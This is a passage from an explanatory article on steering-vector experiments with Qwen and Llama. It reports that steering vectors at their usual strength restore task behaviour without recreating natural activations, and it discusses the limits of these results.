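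A second experiment used ordinary language tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense with Qwen and translating English into Spanish with Llama. Each prompt began with examples whose answers had been shuffled. Shih and colleagues then compared several ways of restoring the right behaviour at the last token of the prompt. They scored each method by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, as a share of the increase from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones.

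| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It worked without recreating the activation that the model has when it does the task normally. Steered and unedited models also behaved differently when Shih and colleagues swapped the labels that stood for each answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse.

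An adapter that matches a capped model's benchmark scores could still diverge from it on inputs outside the benchmark. Exact folding doesn't have this risk. Xu and colleagues found that steering vectors, LoRA and local weight updates trace similar curves of effect and side effect as their strength increases, but these curves, like benchmark scores, only describe outputs.

Shih and colleagues tested steering on one task and at one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, and edited only the last token of the prompt. The natural state might be spread over several tokens or layers. Copying a single activation would then fail even if steering did recreate that state further on.
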